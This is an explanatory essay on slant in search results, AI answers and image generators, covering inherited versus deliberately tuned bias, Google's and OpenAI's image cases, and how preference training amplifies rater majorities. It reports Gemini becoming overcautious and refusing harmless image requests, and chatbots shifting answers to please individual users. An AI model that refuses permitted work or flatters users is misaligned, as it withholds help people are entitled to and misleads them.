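# Search and AI answers tuned toward what society approves of, and whether users have a right to neutral ones

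## Inherited bias, tuned bias and how an answer is made

Search engines and AI chatbots have become the usual way to look something up. Google holds about 90% of the search market, according to *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence* (Negreiro, 2025), and for many queries it now places a summary written by a language model above the links. Answers from these systems can be slanted in two ways. *Inherited bias* is a slant that a system picks up from its training data or the pages it searches, without anyone choosing it. *Preference-aligned bias* is a slant that someone adds because they or others approve of the result. If an image search for "chief executive" shows mostly men because most online photographs of chief executives show men, the bias is inherited. If an engineer then adjusts the search to show more women because the company or its users would prefer that, the engineer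 adds a preference-aligned bias.

Preference-aligned bias is also called "positive bias", where "positive" means only that somebody wanted the slant. A deliberate adjustment can improve on what the web supplies, or it can go badly wrong, as it did in 2024 when Google's Gemini drew ethnically diverse German soldiers of the Second World War.

### One question, three answers

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues put 11,500 queries to three Google products in December 2025. Of these, 1,000 were debate questions, such as whether people should have to eat less meat to reduce global warming. Ordinary Google Search returned a page of about nine ranked links, each with its publisher's name, and left the reader to choose among them. The AI Overview, the summary above those links, gave a few paragraphs of prose with sources attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot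 model of the time with web search switched on, also wrote a finished answer. On the debate questions, 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The question about meat was one of those on which the researchers saw a Google system take a side.

The three products also drew on different pages. Only about one in nine of the pages that either Gemini or ordinary search listed for a debate question appeared on both lists. So the same company gave people different evidence, and sometimes a different verdict, depending on which product they used.

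Someone who reads "yes" at the top of a summary cannot tell where it came from. The retrieved pages may have leaned that way, the model may have picked up the view in training, an instruction may have steered the model toward it, or the answer may be due to chance. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated questions that called for a yes, a no or neither, and the answer changed within a day in up to 28% of cases. A screenshot of one odd answer is therefore weak evidence of slant.

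Google has recently given users less information for judging its answers. In November 2026 it removed the name of the model that writes the answers from the top of AI Mode, its conversational version of search, according to *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reports that for some desktop searches the AI Overview now opens fully expanded and takes up much of the space above the links.

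### Where a slant can enter

A language model starts from text that other people wrote, mostly for other purposes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training collections of three openly documented models and used two other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents in the large web collections had a political lean. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the collection. No laboratory commissioned that mix, so a slant in the source material is normally inherited.

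*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of this kind. Words that often occur together in the collection become likely to occur together in the model's output, so the model learns stereotypes along with grammar. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in more than 780 copies of models saved at successive points in their training. It used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in this score came within the first 7% of pretraining, and the score then stayed roughly level through every later stage. The model also tended to prefer the stereotyped version more strongly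 when the stereotyped association was stronger in the training text, as one would expect of an inherited bias. The test measures only which wording a model gives a higher probability, not what a finished chatbot would tell a user who asked about Italians.

Users interact with a model after *post-training*, the later stages in which it learns how to respond from example answers and ratings. One part of this is *preference training*, which rewards the model for answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. The slant at this stage is usually chosen, at least in the sense that people wrote the example answers or the rating guidelines and picked the raters, but the result can still surprise them.

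Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's political lean comes from post-training. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that post-training a model to be harmless and honest must move it to the left, because developers train for harm avoidance, fairness and respect for expert evidence but not for loyalty or authority. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that models' positions on eight policy issues closely tracked those in their training data (a correlation of 0.88), and that in most models the link was already there before any post-training. Their study covered only eight issues and three model families, and a correlation cannot show that the data caused the positions. Still, they measured the data and the models directly, whereas Hagendorff relies on earlier studies of outputs. Both could be partly right,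 since in the one model whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could inspect, the example answers contained more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

Once the model is in use, the operator can steer it in plain language. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator chooses and places before the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic is unusual in publishing much of its own system prompt text. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) includes instructions to keep disclaimers brief, to offer facts rather than confident recommendations on financial and legal questions, and to decline requests for song lyrics.

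The published prompts leave out some of the model's instructions, though. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks changes to these prompts, asked the model about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to further blocks of instructions, covering search, memory and other features, which Anthropic does not publish (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). Some instructions concern politics directly. In another Anthropic prompt that Willison reproduces, the model is to treat a dispute over export controls like any other current political topic and give a fair account without personal opinions.

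Many systems then rewrite the request. In Google's method, called "query fan-out", the model turns one question into several related searches and combines the results. For the meat question it might search for emissions from cattle, the health effects of eating less meat, or the incomes of farmers, and each search would bring in different pages. The technique is a design choice, but nobody picks the particular searches, so a slant in them probably comes from the model's training. The user's phrasing also matters. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different responses.

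Retrieval and ranking come next. According to Google's documentation of November 2026, quoted at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the ordinary search system first ranks pages from its index. The model then receives snippets from those pages and writes its response, and the system adds links to pages that support the text. Google chose the ranking criteria, so any slant that results from them is partly chosen, even where the aim was reliability and not viewpoint. The pages also bring in inherited slants.

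Outsiders' decisions also affect the answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them block the crawler Google uses to collect material for Gemini. The publishers wanted control over their work and Google respected that, so Gemini answered without some of the best-known news and science sources on the web.

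The last point is the filter that determines whether an answer appears, and in what form. Google designs AI Overviews to avoid highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, but where it draws that line can change without notice. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid queries that got an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. They connect the increase to President Trump's executive order of January 2025 against government pressure on online speech. Two snapshots a year apart cannot establish that connection. But AI answers to health queries in general rose by only 42% in the countries that already had them, so a deliberate change in the rule for Covid looks likely, whatever the motive.

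A filter can also change which model answers. In a prompt for its Opus 5 model, Anthropic explains that a safeguard may have sent the user's question to that model even though the user had selected a different one.

### Whose approval

Calling a bias preference-aligned leaves open whose preference it follows. The most immediate candidates are raters. AI companies pay people to compare answers, and Google has long used raters to judge search results. But raters work from written guidelines, so much of what they approve is what the company has asked them to approve.

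A company can also learn from large numbers of its users. In an interview excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences*, Robby Stein of Google described how staff and automated systems review the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people leave on AI answers. These ratings are closer to public approval, but they come only from users who choose to give them, and users are only part of the public.

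The developer has its own reasons for tuning answers, which need not be moral or political. Anthropic's ban on reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. A government can influence answers through law, through the terms on which it buys software, or by telling a company what it would like. A chatbot may also tune its answers to please the individual user. If it changes its answer on meat to please first a vegan and then a cattle farmer, it misleads at least one of them.

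These targets can conflict. An answer that raters in one country score highly may offend the public in another. "Society approves" is therefore loose shorthand for an identifiable group's approval entering the system at an identifiable point.

### Why the line between inherited and chosen blurs

Inherited and tuned bias are harder to tell apart in a working system than in a definition. Choosing the training data changes a model's bias, whether or not anyone was thinking about bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to an even split on both of their tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who drops Reddit to improve the quality of the prose therefore also changes what the model associates with men and women, and dropping it to reduce bias may not have the intended result.

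Leaving a known slant uncorrected is also a decision. Google says that AI Mode aims to be objective and neutral, but that responses may reflect an imbalance if the vast majority of information on the web favours one view. The web produced the imbalance, but Google knows about it and does not correct it. There is a reasonable case for leaving it alone. Someone at Google would have to decide the right proportions, and the company already concedes that its attempt to be even-handed sometimes produces answers that equate things which are not equivalent.

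One way to sort such cases is by motive. If a company leaves a slant in place because removing it would cost too much, or because nobody can agree on the remedy, the bias is still inherited, and the company tolerates it. If the company leaves it because someone there likes the result, the bias has become preference-aligned, even though nobody changed the system. The answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes internal evidence, such as prompts, rating guidelines or staff messages, which outsiders seldom have.

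### Biased compared with what?

Calling an answer biased also requires a *baseline*, the reference it is supposed to depart from. Yahia and colleagues use an even split between a stereotype and its opposite. This works for a sentence about lazy Italians but less well for one about the sex of nurses, because most nurses are women and a model with no preference either way would misdescribe the profession.

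Different baselines can make the same technology look slanted in opposite directions. Ceron and colleagues find more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in training data. Aral and colleagues find that AI answers cite fewer left-leaning sources, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than Google's ordinary results page links to. The findings are compatible because the first compares training data with an equal split, while the second compares citations with Google's links, which may have a lean of their own.

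Ceron and colleagues prefer to speak of a model's "stance" because readers tend to take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. Hagendorff objects more strongly, arguing that "bias" presupposes an ideal of neutrality that is neither feasible nor desirable. But the claim that aligned models lean left also requires a midpoint. That midpoint need not be an ideal, and "bias" can describe a departure from it without implying that the departure is good or bad.

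The baseline for a neutral answer to the meat question could be the balance of expert opinion, the split in public opinion, equal room for each side, or the pages that the search turned up. The question also has a factual part, how much meat production warms the climate, and a political part, whether anyone should restrict it. A baseline that suits the factual part may be a poor guide to the political one. Scholars have tried to define a neutral answer with such difficulties in mind, and their definitions differ. An AI Overview that opens with "yes" does not treat the two sides equally, but it may still be a faithful summary of the pages underneath it.

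## Image search and image generators: from too few women to Gemini's historical pictures

Slant is easier to measure in pictures than in prose, because anyone can count the women in a hundred pictures of chief executives and compare the total with labour statistics. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the first 100 Google Images results for each of 45 occupations in July 2013. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the people shown, with three workers per picture. They then compared the results with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the share of women in each occupation.

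The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) found that for nearly half of the occupations, the share of women in Google's pictures was within five percentage points of their actual share. Chief executives were one exception. Women made up 11% of the people in the pictures but 27% of actual chief executives in the United States. Among authors, the figures were 25% and 56%. The pictures showed too many women in some other occupations, such as telemarketing, where women were 64% of the people pictured but half of the actual workers.

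Across all the occupations, Kay and colleagues estimated that a job held equally by men and women would have about 45% women in its pictures. They also found that the pictures slightly exaggerated the share of the majority sex in each job, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Many of the "female construction workers" were models in skimpy costumes, and raters generally found people of a job's majority sex more professional-looking.

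The study did not establish whether these slants came from the web or from Google's ranking. When Kay and colleagues showed people sets of pictures with different proportions of men and women, people rated the sets that matched the stereotype higher. A search engine that gave users the results they rated highest could therefore strengthen a stereotype that nobody at the company wanted.

### A correction that depended on the wording

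By 2022, the share of women in Google search results for "CEO" was about the same as in the labour statistics. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, attribute the change to the attention the earlier study received. When they tried slightly longer queries, "CEO United States" returned almost only men, and "CEO UK" returned only men.

Feng and Shah repeated the test for ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query, on Google and on the leading Chinese, South Korean and Russian search engines (Baidu, Naver and Yandex). They collected up to 200 pictures per query, more than 18,000 in total. Adding "United States" changed the share of women on all four engines, by amounts that varied with the occupation. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave different shares.

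In the University of Washington's account of the work, Shah calls this a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which a company fixes one query at a time. The results fit that description but don't prove it, because adding a country changes which web pages match the query, and pages about American chief executives may show more men than pages about chief executives in general. Either way, anyone who checked only the famous query would have concluded that the problem was solved.

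Feng and Shah also proposed a more systematic remedy, a program that goes down the list of results and compares the share of women so far with the share in the labour statistics. If there are too few women, it moves up the next picture of a woman, and it does the same for men. For "CEO United States" this cut their measure of the gap from 0.172 to 0.021. Two other methods, which shuffled the pictures partly at random, helped much less. The successful method works only if someone first specifies the right share.

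### One hundred chief executives, three targets

Suppose a search engine or image generator has to supply 100 pictures of chief executives. Women appear in 11% of the pictures it can draw on, as they did in Google's results in 2013, and hold 27% of the actual jobs. An engineer could aim for the share of women in the source pictures, their share of the actual jobs, or equal numbers of women and men. The table shows the number of women under each target and how far it is above or below each baseline.

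| Target | Women in 100 pictures | Compared with source pictures | Compared with real-world share | Compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pictures | 11 | 0 | −16 | −39 |
| Real-world share | 27 | +16 | 0 | −23 |
| Equal shares | 50 | +39 | +23 | 0 |

Every row contains a single zero, so whichever target the engineer picks, the result is unbiased by that baseline and biased by the other two. An engineer who aims for 27 women and a critic who wanted 50, or who wanted the web as it is, can disagree about whether the result is biased and both be correct.

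The targets suit different purposes. Showing eleven women accurately reflects the available pictures but misleads a pupil who wants to know who runs companies. Twenty-seven is better for the pupil, although it was an American figure for 2012, and the right number would differ for another country or for the largest companies alone. Fifty overstates women's share of the profession, but it may suit a careers website whose owners do not want to imply that the job is for men. Kay and colleagues described a similar choice between accepting the stereotype, matching reality and balancing the sexes, and declined to recommend one.

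A generator that draws only one picture cannot show a share, so the target becomes a probability. Under the real-world target, about 73 of every 100 users who asked for a chief executive would get a man, and none of them could tell from their own picture whether the system was biased.

### DALL-E 2 and the hidden words

An image generator learns from captioned pictures and draws new ones from a *prompt*, the user's written request. OpenAI opened its generator DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. It drew only white-looking men in business suits for the prompt "CEO", according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*.

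OpenAI had found that one of its safety measures could make this slant worse. It used automatic filters to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data, and it tested the filters by training two versions of an earlier model. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. The company suspected that the training data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

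It corrected this by giving some pictures more weight in training. In OpenAI's example, a collection starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter leaves twice as many cats as dogs. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. This kind of weighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%. It was meant to restore the balance of the unfiltered collection, the first target in the table, so the inherited shortage of women remained. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for the next version, DALL-E 3, partly because they had caught a disproportionate number of pictures of women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

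In July 2022 the company made a second change, which worked on the user's request and left the trained model alone. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said only that a new technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. A spokesperson gave more detail for New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). The procedure was roughly this:

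1. The user types a prompt such as "firefighter".
2. The system checks whether the prompt describes a person but leaves out race or gender.
3. If so, it chooses a race and a gender, with weights based on the world's population, and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model draws a picture from the longer prompt, and the user sees the picture but not the added words.

Users had worked out most of this for themselves. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio typed that unfinished phrase as a prompt and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The model had apparently treated the words secretly added to his prompt as the text of the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results from a similar prompt.

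OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not give the two rates behind that ratio, which could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The measure also captures only whether people noticed variety. OpenAI said that the pictures now more accurately reflected the diversity of the world's population, which is different from accurately reflecting who works as a firefighter. About half the world's population is female, so for gender the change amounted to showing equal shares of men and women in every occupation.

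The model's own associations did not change. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed "the user" rather than the model. In their view, the original pictures accurately reproduced the dominance of white people in Western visual culture, so they were not a statistical error.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. By then users had circulated pictures of multiracial Nazis and of medieval British kings with unlikely origins. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows results for a prompt that asked for a "historically accurate depiction" of a medieval British king.

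According to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, Gemini added its own interpretation to the user's request and passed the result to a separate image model, Imagen 2. If so, the method was similar to OpenAI's, except that a language model rewrote the prompts. In its public explanation, Google confirmed that it used Imagen 2 and referred to "tuning", but did not mention rewritten prompts.

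That explanation came from Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president. Google's users live all over the world, wrote Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the feature accordingly, and two things went wrong:

- The tuning did not allow for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting.
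- Over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended. It took harmless requests for sensitive ones and refused them.

The first fault made Gemini produce false pictures, and the second kept it from producing some pictures at all. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports complaints that Gemini played down or ignored white people. Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

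The three targets help explain the first fault. A request for someone walking a dog leaves the person's race open, so a varied set of pictures doesn't contradict it. For German soldiers in 1943, the historical record largely settles the soldiers' race, and ordinary source pictures probably match that record closely. A general push for variety therefore replaced a roughly correct default with a false one. The bias is preference-aligned because Google's staff had approved of variety, but there is no sign that anyone had approved of these particular pictures.

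In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that some responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes and more testing before launches. Google began to bring back pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users and prompts in English, according to its *New in Gemini*. A later US government order on AI purchases cites historical pictures like Gemini's.

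### The case for correcting pictures

The main argument for correction is that pictures influence what people believe about the world. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this in an experiment that randomly assigned 423 Americans to three groups. One group used Google Images to find pictures of occupations, another used Google News to find written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Each participant looked up 22 items and rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

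People who had searched for pictures rated occupations on average 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The picture group also showed a stronger bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations, including three days later, but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call these test results suggestive, partly because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are.

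An average shift of 0.06 is small, though people see many pictures. The experiment also compared pictures with text, so it cannot show what corrected pictures would do. An earlier study by Kay and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. These experiments don't show that the effect lasts for years, but there is some evidence that it influences decisions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports an experiment with 459 people in which searching for pictures of occupations also strengthened age-related gender bias in hiring preferences.

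These findings are a good reason to correct the number of women from 11 to 27, but a weaker reason to raise it to 50. If pictures shape beliefs, equal shares will lead some viewers to overestimate how many women run companies. Someone who favours equal shares therefore needs a further aim, such as widening the range of careers girls consider. Kay and colleagues thought balanced pictures might weaken stereotypes in the long run but lower users' ratings of the results at first.

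There is also a commercial argument for varied pictures that does not depend on social effects. A generator usually doesn't know who is using it or what sort of person they want to see. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* points out that a varied set of pictures raises the chance that one of them will satisfy the user the first time.

### The case against

The simplest objection to correction is that it can produce falsehoods, and this happens with generators other than Gemini. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports tests in which researchers added diversity instructions to prompts for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, then checked the pictures against the people involved in the historical events. In the tests on race, the instructions increased diversity in 54.7% of cases. The pictures became less accurate in 63.8% of those,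 or about a third of all cases.

This objection is strongest when a picture can be factually wrong, and it has little force against a varied set of dog walkers. It also counts against leaving pictures unadjusted, since showing women as 11% of chief executives was itself misleading. A system that first looked up who was present at an event, and varied only the details not on record, would avoid most of the problem.

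Secrecy is a separate complaint, which more historically accurate pictures would not resolve. OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 users' requests without showing them, so users could not tell whether the person in a picture reflected the training data, chance or an instruction from OpenAI. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency the public could not judge the quality of such models or how much bias they had inherited. OpenAI also declined to let the magazine run its own tests. Showing users the full prompt would resolve much of this complaint, and would have let the people who asked for a medieval king see what had gone wrong.

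Other critics think adding words to prompts is too shallow a fix. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's change "a sticking plaster" that did not address the underlying social problem. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) doubts that changing prompts will be enough and asks whether developers can make the training data more diverse. Even with more diverse data, somebody would still have to decide how many women the pictures of chief executives should show.

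### Image tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer generators have not converged on any of the three targets. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 8,000 pictures in all. Men appeared in 76.4% of them, and the share of women was on average 20 to 46 percentage points below the US labour statistics. SDXL was more skewed than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. A preliminary comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations.

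Other tests used an equal split between men and women as the baseline, or looked for stereotypes. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), none of the four generators came reliably close to an equal split across 30 professions. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that gender-neutral prompts produced mostly male chief executives and mostly female nurses, although it used only ten pictures per occupation from each model.

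As with Google's search results, a small change in the request can bring a stereotype back. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for two people in one picture and found gender stereotypes about occupations in over 74% of the results. Male stereotypes were more common than in pictures of one person. They propose having a language model inspect each finished picture and send back corrections, a method that scored nearly perfectly on their own test.

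In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts named no occupation and asked only for a photorealistic "person", "human being", "individual" or "someone". Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results depended heavily on the wording. Its model drew a man in 99.2% of pictures for "a human being" and a woman in 72.5% for "someone".

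Software that estimated race from faces classified about 96% of the people generated by each model as white. That label may be too coarse, because Google's model produced a wider range of skin tones than is apparent from the racial categories. Still, the figures are far from the world-population weights that OpenAI described in 2022.

Balestri treated both models as black boxes and made no claim about the companies' intentions. Google's 93.7% is hard to explain by the web alone, because Guilbeault and colleagues found more men than women in online pictures across most social categories. The figure could come from the choice of training pictures, later tuning toward pictures that raters like, or something else. Balestri also used the companies' developer interfaces, whereas the consumer apps may rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it.

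## How training on human approval gives a language model political leanings

A language model can acquire a political leaning from preference training without anyone instructing it to. If the raters like one political framing slightly better than another, the training can push the model to use that framing almost every time. By contrast, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2's pictures by adding words to users' prompts, and once people discovered the words, they could see what the company wanted.

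### From ratings to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two parts. The company first trains the model on example answers written by people or by other models, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The model then writes its own answers to prompts, the company scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings.

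The reward model learns from pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

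Suppose the prompt asks whether people should have to eat less meat. Answer A opens with greenhouse gases and answer B with people's freedom to choose their food. Both are accurate, and 60% of raters prefer A. The formula fits this split when A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, so the scores still reflect how divided the raters were at this stage.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the mix of answers that does best under these rules. For two answers it comes to this:

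$$\text{odds of A after training} = \text{odds of A before training} \times \left(\frac{60}{40}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the power of 10 is about 58. A model that used the two openings equally often before training would then use A about 58 times for every B, or 98% of the time. If only 55% of raters had preferred A, the model would still use it 88% of the time. With an 80 to 20 split, Slocum and colleagues' own example, B would appear about once in a million answers.

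The result also depends on the starting model. The table shows how often the model would give answer A after training if 60% of raters preferred that answer.

| Share of A before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

The model matches the raters' split only if it starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, a much stronger penalty than developers normally use. If it already strongly favours A, the answer that 40% of raters wanted almost disappears at either setting. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) introduces the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this. With no penalty at all, the best strategy would be to give the majority's answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

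Some amplification is useful. If A were correct and 40% of the raters had made a mistake, a model that gave A 98% of the time would be better than one that gave it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the comparisons they used, and that much of this was probably random error. But the reward model gives each answer a single score, so it treats a political disagreement the same as a mistake. To address this, they add a separate term to the training that rewards variety. In theory, this term can make the model's answers match the raters' split exactly, but in practice answer quality began to fall before that point.

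The scores reflect both the raters' opinions and associations that the reward model inherits from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In the researchers' own training runs, offsetting this kind of difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

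### Which stage sets the stance

The meat example assumes that raters are comparing answers with different political messages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens and at which stage of post-training a model's positions change. They trained four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

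Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest changes. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became hardly any more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points. These shifts match the training data, since about 72% of the relevant material in WildChat was neutral and 67% of that in Alpaca was supportive.

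Neither collection was meant to teach politics. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because the answers in it came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who trains on WildChat therefore copies OpenAI's caution, perhaps without knowing it, so a preference-aligned bias in GPT-3.5 becomes an inherited bias in the new model.

Preference training on two popular public datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but it varied with the training method and was sometimes substantial. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1 point under DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rose by 20 points under PPO, which uses a reward model, and by 27 under another method, SimPO. On abortion, no method raised the probability by more than 11 points.

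The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. When support was preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a supportive answer on immigration by 53 percentage points, and SimPO raised it by 15. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposing answers, because fine-tuning had left it with a low probability of giving them.

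PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, although these artificial raters were in effect unanimous and the formula therefore predicts an almost complete shift. The formula describes the best possible end point, and a real training run can stop well short of it, especially when the penalty holds the model close to where it began. Bhatia and colleagues found larger shifts under PPO when they weakened the penalty. The 98% in the meat example is therefore the limit toward which training pushes, not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

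All these models were small, and the main datasets were public. Commercial developers use private data that may include many more comparisons on political questions. The synthetic data suggests that such comparisons could shift a model's political leanings considerably.

### What remains inside the model

A model that has learned to give balanced answers still has partisan associations from pretraining. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for these associations inside Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, starting with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers. In a middle layer of the post-trained model, a weighted sum of those numbers separated Republican from Democratic tweets well, and Tam could use the same sum to give any text a partisan score.

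Both versions of the model then completed 84 sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be..." to "The best way to cook a steak is...". The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 before post-training and from −0.01 to 0.39 after it. The original model's completions favored no consistent side and tended to adopt whatever voice the opening words suggested. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people", and finished a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. After post-training, the model listed arguments for and against abortion access and described the think tank from the outside.

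Tam then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler components called features. Five of these features responded to clearly partisan material, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. In the original model they were occasionally active, sometimes on unrelated text such as a sentence about a healthy breakfast. In the finished model, all five stayed at zero for all 84 sentences.

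Turning the features up by hand affected the two versions differently. With the anti-Biden feature amplified, the original model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the finished model still calmly explained what they were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting what the model writes.

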